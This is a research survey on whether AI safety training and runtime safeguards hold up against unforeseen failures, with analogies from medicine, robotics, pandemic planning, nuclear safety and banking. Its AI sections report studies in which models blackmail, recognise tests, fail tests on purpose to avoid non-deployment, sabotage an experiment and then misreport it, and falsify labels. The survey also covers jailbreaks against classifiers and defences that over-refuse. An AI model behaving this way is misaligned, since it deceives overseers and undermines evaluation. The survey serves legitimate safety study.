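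Making the training chats more varied also helped. The team added descriptions of tools to some chats and varied the instructions more, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its honeypot results improved faster than with the original chats alone, by a small but significant amount.

### How training on a test spoils it

Developers can test whether good behaviour carries over by using a failure they left out of training. Once they train on that failure, passing the test shows only that the training worked on its target. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots lowered the measured misconduct rate but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the remaining misconduct harder to detect.

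Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on these honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed that difference.

A hypothetical example shows how much less informative a test can become when models are trained on it. Suppose half of a company's models have a broad fault, and the test fails 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. A model that passes has a 9.5% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the company trains every model on the test, after which 2% of faulty models and 1% of sound ones fail. A model that passes now has a 49.7% chance of being faulty, almost the same as the 50% chance before testing.

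Training on honeypots may also teach a model to recognise them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises this possibility, for example where developers generate the training and test scenarios in the same way. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Recognising tests does seem to have affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

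Honeypot training can't be the only reason models recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Opus 4.5 ended up mentioning tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, even though the two were trained differently.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). They think it sensible to train directly on these. But when a fault is one symptom of a much broader failure, and developers use that symptom to test for the failure, training on it hides the problem. Kutasov and colleagues see blackmail as such a symptom. The distinction is hard to apply because developers have to decide which kind of fault they are dealing with before they start training.

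### When a model recognises the test

Broad training can produce misleading test results too. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models on general principles against deception. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, reports that some of the training at least doubled how often OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it might be in a test. If a model deceives less after such training, even on unfamiliar tests, this may be partly because it suspects it is being tested.

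The researchers edited this reasoning to see whether it affected behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when they deleted remarks about tests and less often when they inserted them. A fall in deception on any test, even an unfamiliar one, could come partly from the model recognising the test. Hobbhahn describes the effect as clear but incomplete, so recognition may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers had also removed examples that mentioned tests from the training data, but such remarks still became more common during training.

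OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces part of this habit to a stage before any safety training, when OpenAI rewarded o3 for solving difficult tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Between the end of that stage and its release, o3 improved on one test and got worse on another. In a scenario with pressure to falsify logs, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about hidden graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model became more honest or just stopped writing such reasoning down. In another scenario, where o3 learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, deliberate failure rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5% to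 54.5%. These figures reflect o3's ordinary training, not the special training against deception, but they show why a good result on one unfamiliar test is weak evidence about the next.

Counting how often models mention being tested may also understate how often they recognise tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

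More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of test recognition to compare GPT-5.2 in conventional tests and in simulations of its ordinary use. On all three measures, the rate in simulations was within 2.6 times the rate in real use, much closer than the rate in conventional tests. But realism has a limit, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains. Many dangerous failures can occur only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model with this information could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are.

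### Misconduct that appears only in some contexts

A model can also pass a test without recognising it as a test, because the test lacks the features that trigger its misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The models had learned to cheat on their training tasks to earn rewards, and then misbehaved in other ways too. Safety training on chats eliminated the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tests.

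This seems to conflict with the success of the advice data, which also consisted of chats. The content of the chats may explain the difference, since the advice was about ethical dilemmas and gave detailed reasons. The cause of the misconduct may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues were filling a gap in a model's training, whereas the earlier team was trying to undo something its models had already learned. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards, and neither study shows whether the advice data would have repaired the models that had learned to cheat.

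Dubiński and colleagues studied a related failure, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful advice or praise Nazis in unrelated conversations. They tested three remedies: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three worked on standard tests, but some bad behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the bad examples or the added instruction.

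In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave no harmful answers when told the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip.

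After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were harmful. This rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. Someone who didn't know the training data contained flawed code would have little reason to try this.

The other two remedies had very different results. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples after it had learned from flawed code removed most of the problem. It then gave harmful answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the coding instructions. The added instruction was less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in a certain format. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", this almost never happened unless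 the instruction appeared again, in which case the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often brought the behaviour back.

Giving reasons also helped in an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The team trained the model to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers as a game. When they later repeated the instruction, 6.3% of the model's answers to other questions were harmful, compared with 3.1% if the training examples had included reasoning that explained the wrong answers. This fits Anthropic's finding that reasons matter more than correct choices alone, although the experiments were small and used deliberately bad data.

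### New failures after the old test

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its newest model no longer blackmailed anyone in the original test. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, then looked for other failures. They wrote fictional workplace scenarios and used an AI auditor to play the people and operate the tools. They tested models from six companies, usually running each model 20 times per scenario.

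In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported a successful run and admitted this only when asked directly. In another, the founder of a failing company asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, models had to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, and the models were told that an honest label would help train future models not to refuse. In the last scenario, models saw evidence that an AI company was publishing a misleading safety result.

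| Failure | Highest rate | Rates for Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | None in 100 runs |
| Altering records to hide the payment | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | 0 to 8 of 20 runs |
| Giving a false label to protect a refusal | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 answers | 62% to 86% of 90 answers |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | 0 to 3 of 20 runs |

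These rates show that a model can pass the blackmail test and still fail elsewhere, but they don't measure how well safety training carries over. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined the scenarios by testing them on particular models, which makes those models look worse than others. The samples are also small. By the team's method for calculating margins of error, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

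The false labels raise the possibility that broad ethical training might make a model less willing to commit blackmail but more willing to mislead its operators for a cause it treats as good. The Claude models often gave moral reasons for the false labels. When the prompt reversed the consequences, so that a false label would help train away refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell from 74% to 3%.

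No experiment has yet tested this explanation. Lynch and colleagues chose cases about distress in AI systems and mass surveillance because Claude models often treat these subjects as morally important. That choice could explain the lower rates for other companies' models, which were between 1% and 14% for the four they report in most detail. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the same model on the same cases with and without the ethical training.

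A narrow fix worked fairly well on this fault. When the team specified that a refusal counts as non-compliance whatever the reason, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 86% to 7%. But in 76% of cases the model gave no usable label, mostly because it openly declined to choose one. The operator would have fewer labels but would know which cases needed a human decision.

### Can anyone sample unforeseen failures?

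Researchers had to imagine a scenario before they could test it, so even the new failures of summer 2026 are not a random sample of unanticipated failures. The false labels came closest to being unanticipated, because Lynch and colleagues first noticed them while reviewing transcripts for another purpose. The experiments therefore can't show what share of all unanticipated failures S and R would each stop, which is what comparing them requires. They show only how each kind of training performs on failures that researchers held back or went looking for.

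Real incidents are better evidence because nobody designed them as tests of safety training. Anthropic reviewed incidents in which Claude models misbehaved while following instructions to conduct a cyberattack. The models tried to stop the task in some cases and never tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't give Claude those instructions. It then recreated one incident in a simulation to test two newer models.

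Such a simulation can show whether new models repeat an old failure, but the developer already knows about that failure. If the developer then trains on it, the test loses its value, just as the blackmail test did. OpenAI also warns that when developers turn the misconduct they catch into tests and train models to pass them, they may favour models that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

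To keep measuring whether training carries over, a developer could set aside some incidents and use them only for testing. Kutasov and colleagues valued the blackmail test partly because it was so unlike the rest of their training data. The drawback is that the developer can't train against a known fault directly and must rely on broader training to correct it. This is easier to justify for a fault that does little harm, or that other safeguards can catch, than for one that could cause serious harm before the next round of training.

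## What do broad safeguards on running AI systems cost, and do they hold?

Besides training a model for safety before people use it, developers can add safeguards that work while the system runs, such as a filter on every request or a check on every action. These may catch failures that training did not prevent, but they may also make the system refuse harmless requests, do its tasks less well, respond more slowly or need more computing power.

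These drawbacks affect all of the system's work, but the protection matters only when something harmful comes up. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops half of the harmful requests but wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 999 harmless ones and stops 50 harmful ones, a ratio of about 20 to 1.

### Side effects of 11 defences

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured all four kinds of cost for 11 published defences on six small open models from 2024. It used five public benchmarks. One contains plainly worded requests, some unsafe and others harmless but with alarming words. Another contains ordinary user requests, and the other three test mathematics, instruction following and specialist knowledge. An AI model labelled the responses as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the researchers checked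 200 of the labels by hand.

The table gives the lowest and highest results for four of the defences. The first two columns of results cover six models and the last covers three.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | Accuracy lost on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5–31.5% | 1.6–2.8% | – |
| Self-Defend: the model examines the request before answering | 0–8.5% | 4.4–67.7% | 0–54 points |
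| Perplexity filter: blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 7–28% | 42.9–44.9% | 0 points |
| SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies of the request | 7–28.1% | 1.6–4.7% | 8–26 points |
| Self-Paraphrase: the model rewords the request first | 19.1–31.5% | 2.0–7.1% | 15–23 points |

Self-Defend gave the best protection but made some models much less useful. On Mistral, it cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 28% to 1%, but full refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2% to 67.7% and maths accuracy fell from 55% to 1%. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, Self-Defend would refuse about 2,400 more ordinary requests for each extra unsafe one it stopped.

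Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters such as the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and need little computing. But in their own tests, assistants with the perplexity filter refused more than 40% of ordinary requests, and few people would keep using such an assistant. The filter also accepted almost as many unsafe requests as the undefended models did. However, its designers meant it to detect disguised attacks, and this test used plainly worded requests, so it doesn't show how well any of the 11 defences resist disguised ones.

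SmoothLLM refused few ordinary requests, but it increased delay and energy use on one model by more than 400% because it makes the model produce several answers instead of one. Across all the tests of task performance, the effects of defences ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 78.

A defence that works on one model can fail on another. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, reduced the share of unsafe requests accepted from 18.1% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on a Llama model. A developer who replaces the underlying model therefore needs to retest the defence, even if users' requests stay the same.

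### How did constitutional classifiers become cheaper?

Anthropic has greatly reduced these costs for one kind of safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to recognise harmful content in another model's conversations. The developers write rules about which content is allowed, which they call a constitution (separate from the principles for Claude's own conduct). A language model uses these rules to generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and the classifiers learn from the examples. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

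Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of its safeguard withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most harmful questions in a subject. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In an automated test, a model guarded by an improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The improved version needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from real use, an increase that was not statistically significant. In a week-long public trial, the safeguard held for five days before four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

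*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in two main ways. First, the new system evaluates each answer together with the request, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. Second, it works in two stages. A detector called a probe, which takes very little compute, reads the internal activations that the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a suspicious score leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

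The developers compared four systems. They counted a vulnerability as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
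| One classifier that sees both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system did better than the earlier design on every reported measure, so it did not improve one at the expense of another. Some of the steps between the two designs did have drawbacks. Judging both sides of the conversation increased compute by half, and adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%.

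The clearest improvement is in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different measurements. In the direct comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

The evidence for better protection is weaker, because testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system. If that system were as vulnerable as the earlier design, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 15% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed.

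Like the residual-current device, these classifiers cover many forms of misuse within a narrow subject. The versions compared here screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop fraud or blackmail. Sharma and colleagues trained them on examples in many wordings, styles and languages so that they would recognise a forbidden request however someone phrased it.

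The narrow subject probably also helps keep refusals low, because most conversations have nothing to do with such weapons. But chemists and biologists could be refused much more often than the 0.05% average. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### A narrow fix for needless refusals

Developers may also try to correct needless refusals directly, which can weaken protection elsewhere. Goyal and Daumé (2026, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*) studied steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. They wanted models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To preserve justified refusals, they also included harmful requests and suitable refusals in the examples they used to calculate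 the change.

They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalisation, which is meant to reduce needless refusals while preserving justified ones. In the last column, the harmful requests came with adversarial prompts (jailbreaks).

| Model | Suspicious but harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses under adversarial prompts |
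|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

All five steering methods made all four models less safe under adversarial prompts, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. A developer who checked only the first two columns of results would have missed this and concluded that steering worked. Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on Qwen's activations, which were similar for harmless requests and for harmful requests with adversarial prompts. Steering that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests would therefore also make it more likely to answer these harmful ones.

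On Llama 8B, steering gained 9 points on suspicious but harmless requests and lost 25 on adversarial ones. By the earlier break-even condition, if a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, steering does more harm than good once adversarial requests exceed 0.09/(0.09 + 25), or about 0.4%, of the two kinds combined. Including the smaller loss on plainly harmful requests would lower this threshold further.

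Developers could add adversarial prompts to the steering examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not carry over to new attacks. They also found a similar failure without an attacker, in which models steered to trust a supplied text over their own memory became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

### Does safety learned on one patient transfer to others?

Control systems act on the physical world, so an unsafe action can do harm directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied systems that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The systems are trained by trial and error to earn rewards for good control while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. The researchers trained eight such algorithms on one simulated patient from each group, then tested them on nine others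 whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose in the target range for 83–89% of the time. For new patients, this fell to 74–78%. A fall of ten percentage points means 2.4 more hours a day with glucose too high or too low. The safety requirements were more than 80% of the time in range and a risk score below 5. All seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients, but none met either on the new ones. The eighth did slightly better on the new patients than on the training patients, but only because it had controlled the training patients' glucose badly, keeping it in range 37% of the time.

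Kwon and colleagues then added a runtime check. It uses a patient's recent readings to predict how their glucose would respond to each likely recommendation, and makes the system less likely to choose those predicted to lead to dangerous levels. If glucose falls below an emergency threshold, the check blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates regardless of the prediction.

The check increased time in range in 22 of 24 combinations of algorithm and type of treatment. The largest gain was 14 points, for patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps. By a rough calculation from the averages, the check recovered between a fifth and nine-tenths of what the seven algorithms had lost on new patients. But for type 2 patients without pumps, the check made glucose more variable with three of the eight algorithms. Large swings can be harmful even if glucose spends more time in range.

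A simpler check with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It responded to high glucose with too much insulin, which made glucose fall too low. The check then recommended food, and the cycle began again. The predictive check avoids many such swings, but it still depends on the algorithm it corrects. The fixed rules sometimes worked better with the two weakest algorithms.

The check also has a probabilistic guarantee against low glucose, but only if prediction errors stay within a stated margin. A shift that pushes errors beyond that margin can void the guarantee, and Kwon and colleagues name unannounced meals and acute stress as possible causes. The predictor learned from the same simulator that the team used for testing, so moving to real patients would be a further shift.

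### A walking robot on unfamiliar maps

Cinun and Hu (2026) built a similar safeguard, SAFTER, for a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. An ordinary filter checks whether a command is safe now, while SAFTER also checks whether the robot could still stop in time afterwards and changes the command if not. The check takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for a direct method that handles each safety condition separately. The robot generally takes longer to reach its goal with SAFTER than with ordinary filters.

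Cinun and Hu trained the robot on five simulated maps, then tested it on three new ones. The low-shift map kept the obstacles in rows but added more of them, the medium-shift map narrowed the gaps between rows, and the high-shift map had obstacles of new shapes and sizes with even tighter gaps.

Which method succeeds more often can depend on the size of the shift. SEA-Nav succeeded in 93.8% of runs under low shift but in none under high shift, while CBF-RL succeeded in 61.2% and 31.0%. SAFTER did better than both at each level, with 98.8% and 61.4%, so choosing among the three on success in these tests involves no trade-off.

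A trade-off did appear between two versions of SAFTER. One was trained with a reward term that discouraged the robot from proposing commands that the filter had to correct, and the other without it. Dropping the term lowered success under low shift but raised it under medium and high shift. The figures after ± show the spread across 25 batches of runs.

| Map | Success with the term | Success without it | Collisions and falls with the term | Collisions and falls without it |
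|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | 98.8% ± 2.2 | 95.6% ± 4.9 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium shift | 88.6% ± 7.3 | 94.4% ± 4.4 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| High shift | 61.4% ± 10.2 | 76.2% ± 9.2 | 38.6% | 20.6% |

A possible reason is that a robot trained to avoid corrections learns habits suited to its training maps, whereas unfamiliar maps require more corrections.

Suppose a robot meets only low-shift and high-shift maps, and h is the share of runs on high-shift maps. Dropping the term loses 3.2 points of success on low-shift maps and gains 14.8 on high-shift ones. The two versions are equal when

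3.2(1 − h) = 14.8h,

which gives h = 3.2/18.0, or about 18%. If the unfamiliar maps were medium-shift instead, the gain would be only 5.8 points and the break-even share about 36%.

If the 25 batches are treated as independent, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5 points under low shift and from about 9 to 20 points under high shift. The break-even share for high-shift maps could then range from 5% to 36%. Cinun and Hu tested policies they had already trained, so these ranges don't show how much the results would change if they trained the robot again.

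The break-even share also depends on counting every unsuccessful run equally. Without the term, the robot collided or fell less often on all three maps, including the low-shift one, but it ran out of time in 3–4% of runs on each map, which never happened with the term. If running out of time does no harm, the version without the term is safer at any value of h.

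## How have safety rules in other fields fared when an unexpected failure came?

Most of what people know about how large public safeguards perform comes from official inquiries into single disasters, because nobody can rerun a pandemic or a tsunami the way researchers can rerun a robot simulation. Pandemic planners, nuclear engineers, bank regulators and the aviation industry all had rules closely fitted to an expected failure, and each faced a different one.

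### A pandemic plan for influenza

When Covid-19 reached the United Kingdom in 2020, the only UK-wide pandemic strategy was a 2011 Department of Health plan for influenza. According to Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first volume from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. The planners also assumed that almost nothing could stop a new virus from spreading across the country, so they concentrated on coping with the effects. The authorities aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

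The planners thought the influenza strategy would adapt to other diseases, and it named SARS, a coronavirus disease, as an example. People in the field summed up the idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But Covid was too unlike influenza for the strategy, which had no system for large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. NHS England had such routines in a separate programme for rare and very dangerous infections, but Covid was too widespread for that programme, which nobody had planned to expand.

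The government virtually abandoned the strategy when the pandemic came. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that officials devised lockdown as they went along, with no guidelines on when to start and no clear idea of what it would achieve. Some of the preparation was still useful. For example, the Coronavirus Act 2020 drew on a draft bill that officials had written for an influenza pandemic. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and Hallett cites an estimate that it will cost the government over £376 billion.

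Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus mattered much less than the doctrine of managing a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. He had a reason to blame the doctrine, since he had inherited it, though he had also been responsible for it for 18 months before Covid arrived. But the plan's own figures support him. Safeguard S stops 98% of the failures its designers expect, whereas the influenza strategy accepted that hundreds of thousands of people might die in the pandemic it was written for. The strategy was specialised but lacked the usual advantage of specialisation, which is strong protection against the expected failure. A better plan could have improved protection against both diseases, though contact tracing would probably help less against influenza, which spreads between people faster.

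A plan can also be too strong for the emergency that comes. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, and an official review recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response in proportion to the risk. The 2011 strategy adopted this principle, but Hallett found its descriptions of mild, moderate and severe outbreaks too vague to use. She wanted planners to set out responses in advance for diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to more than 10% of those infected.

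Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, told the inquiry that no department has the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency, which is the main argument against broader planning. Hallett agreed that a prescriptive economic plan would have been of little use, but thought the Treasury could have prepared a range of options. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that it was impossible to have a response ready for every possible event, but that some general capabilities were useful in many of them.

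The UK government has largely adopted this view. Its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 document in March 2026, and its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* puts the funding at around £1 billion. According to its *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the four UK governments should hold a broad range of equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can adapt to different diseases. They should also prepare for five routes of transmission: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. Some capabilities, such as laboratories, help with all five, while others, such as mosquito control, help with only one. The UK government still wants specialised preparation in the form of tested plans for each route in England.

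If the next pandemic were as expensive as Covid, the £1 billion programme would pay for itself by cutting the £376 billion cost by about 0.3%. But the comparison leaves out what the new approach may cost later. The UK government accepts that responding early can mean large responses to outbreaks that never become pandemics. Stocks also expire and trained staff leave, so a country that waits 30 years for the next pandemic has to pay for much of its preparation more than once.

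The government tested its preparations in a national exercise called Pegasus, which used a scenario unlike earlier pandemics. The disease was an enterovirus, one of a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness*, the lessons should apply to a range of diseases. An unfamiliar disease is a better test of broad preparation than a repeat of Covid, but an exercise with one disease can't show how the country would cope with diseases that spread by the other four routes. The government plans to publish the full results in winter 2026.

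### Higher ground or portable pumps?

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. A tsunami some 13 metres high reached the plant about 50 minutes later.

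The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) traces how TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimated the largest tsunami to expect. The original permits assumed a height of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. A new method raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and each time TEPCO raised its seawater cooling pumps. But the ground around the first four reactors was only 10 metres above the reference sea level, and much of the emergency equipment was in basements.

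Water up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the buildings and ruined pumps, switchboards, batteries and generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Three reactors melted down within about three days. One generator at the sixth reactor, cooled by air instead of seawater, survived and kept the fifth and sixth reactors safe.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about the same height. Its owner had also estimated early on, from past records, that a tsunami would reach only about 3 metres. But its engineers had already compared possible ground levels and favoured about 15 metres. An expert committee also warned that an earthquake further south, like one in the year 869, could produce a higher wave. The owner built the plant at 14.8 metres.

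| Plant | Estimated wave in 2011 | Ground level of main site | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 m | 10 m (reactors 1–4), 13 m (reactors 5–6) | Three reactors melted down |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 12 m | Flooding disabled most generators, but staff restored cooling |
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | The main site stayed dry, and all three reactors shut down safely |

The IAEA (2012), the United Nations' nuclear agency, reported that an international inspection team found Onagawa "remarkably undamaged", but the plant's escape was narrower than that suggests. The nearby coast sank by more than a metre during the earthquake, which would have reduced the 1.8-metre margin to less than a metre. Seawater also entered the basement of one reactor building and disabled two emergency generators, and an electrical fault started a fire. Three other generators and one of five outside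 power lines still worked, so the plant's safety didn't depend on its height alone.

At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, one outside power line survived, which kept the control room instruments working. Over the next 36 hours, staff replaced damaged pump motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable. Nobody had planned this repair, but it worked because the staff had power, skill, spare parts and time.

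American regulators drew on this kind of recovery. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) required every US plant to prepare for disasters worse than it was designed to withstand. Operators first use installed equipment to keep the fuel cool, then connect portable equipment from elsewhere on the site, such as pumps and generators, until outside help can take over indefinitely. The regulator had required similar preparations since 2002, following the September 11 attacks, but only for damage to part of a single reactor unit. The new order assumed that every reactor on a site might lose power and normal cooling at once.

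Extra height and portable pumps protect against different kinds of change. Raising a site from 10 to 15 metres protects it from larger waves but not from a fire in a switch room. A pump on a trailer can help whether a wave, a fire or a storm has disabled the fixed pumps, but it doesn't keep water out, and it helps only if people can reach and connect it in time. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, Onagawa's height widened the range of one modifier, wave size, while the American equipment covers more values of another, the cause of the power loss. The second approach resembles what the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called resilience, the capacity to recover from unforeseen dangers.

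Portable equipment still needs its own safety margin, because a flood can also reach the shed where operators store it. The regulator's members disagreed partly over this in 2019, when they voted three to two to make the order a permanent rule. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the dissenters objected that operators didn't have to use newer data on floods and earthquakes in these plans.

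The cost was much higher than the industry's first comments suggested. Nuclear Engineering International (2012) reported that the equipment would probably be relatively cheap. *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, later put the industry's spending on all its changes after Fukushima at more than $4 billion, without saying how much went on portable equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) gives a much smaller figure, $7.2 million, but this covers only what the permanent rule added, mostly paperwork, after operators had already bought the equipment.

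Nobody knows how much the spending reduced risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States. It required the equipment as part of the "adequate protection" of the public, and US rules don't require it to weigh benefits against costs for such measures. No American plant has yet faced a disaster on that scale, so drills and inspections are the main evidence that the equipment would work.

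### Risk weights and the leverage ratio

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the international Basel rules tied the required capital to the expected riskiness of a bank's assets. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a risk weight, added up the results and held capital equal to at least 8% of the total. A leverage ratio instead requires the same percentage for every asset. The table compares the two requirements for £100 billion of a single kind of asset, using typical weights from the period and the 3% leverage ratio that regulators adopted later.

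| Assets worth £100 billion | Risk weight | Capital at 8% of weighted assets | Capital at a 3% leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds of the safest countries | 0% | £0 | £3 billion |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | £1.6 billion | £3 billion |
| Loans to companies without a credit rating | 100% | £8 billion | £3 billion |

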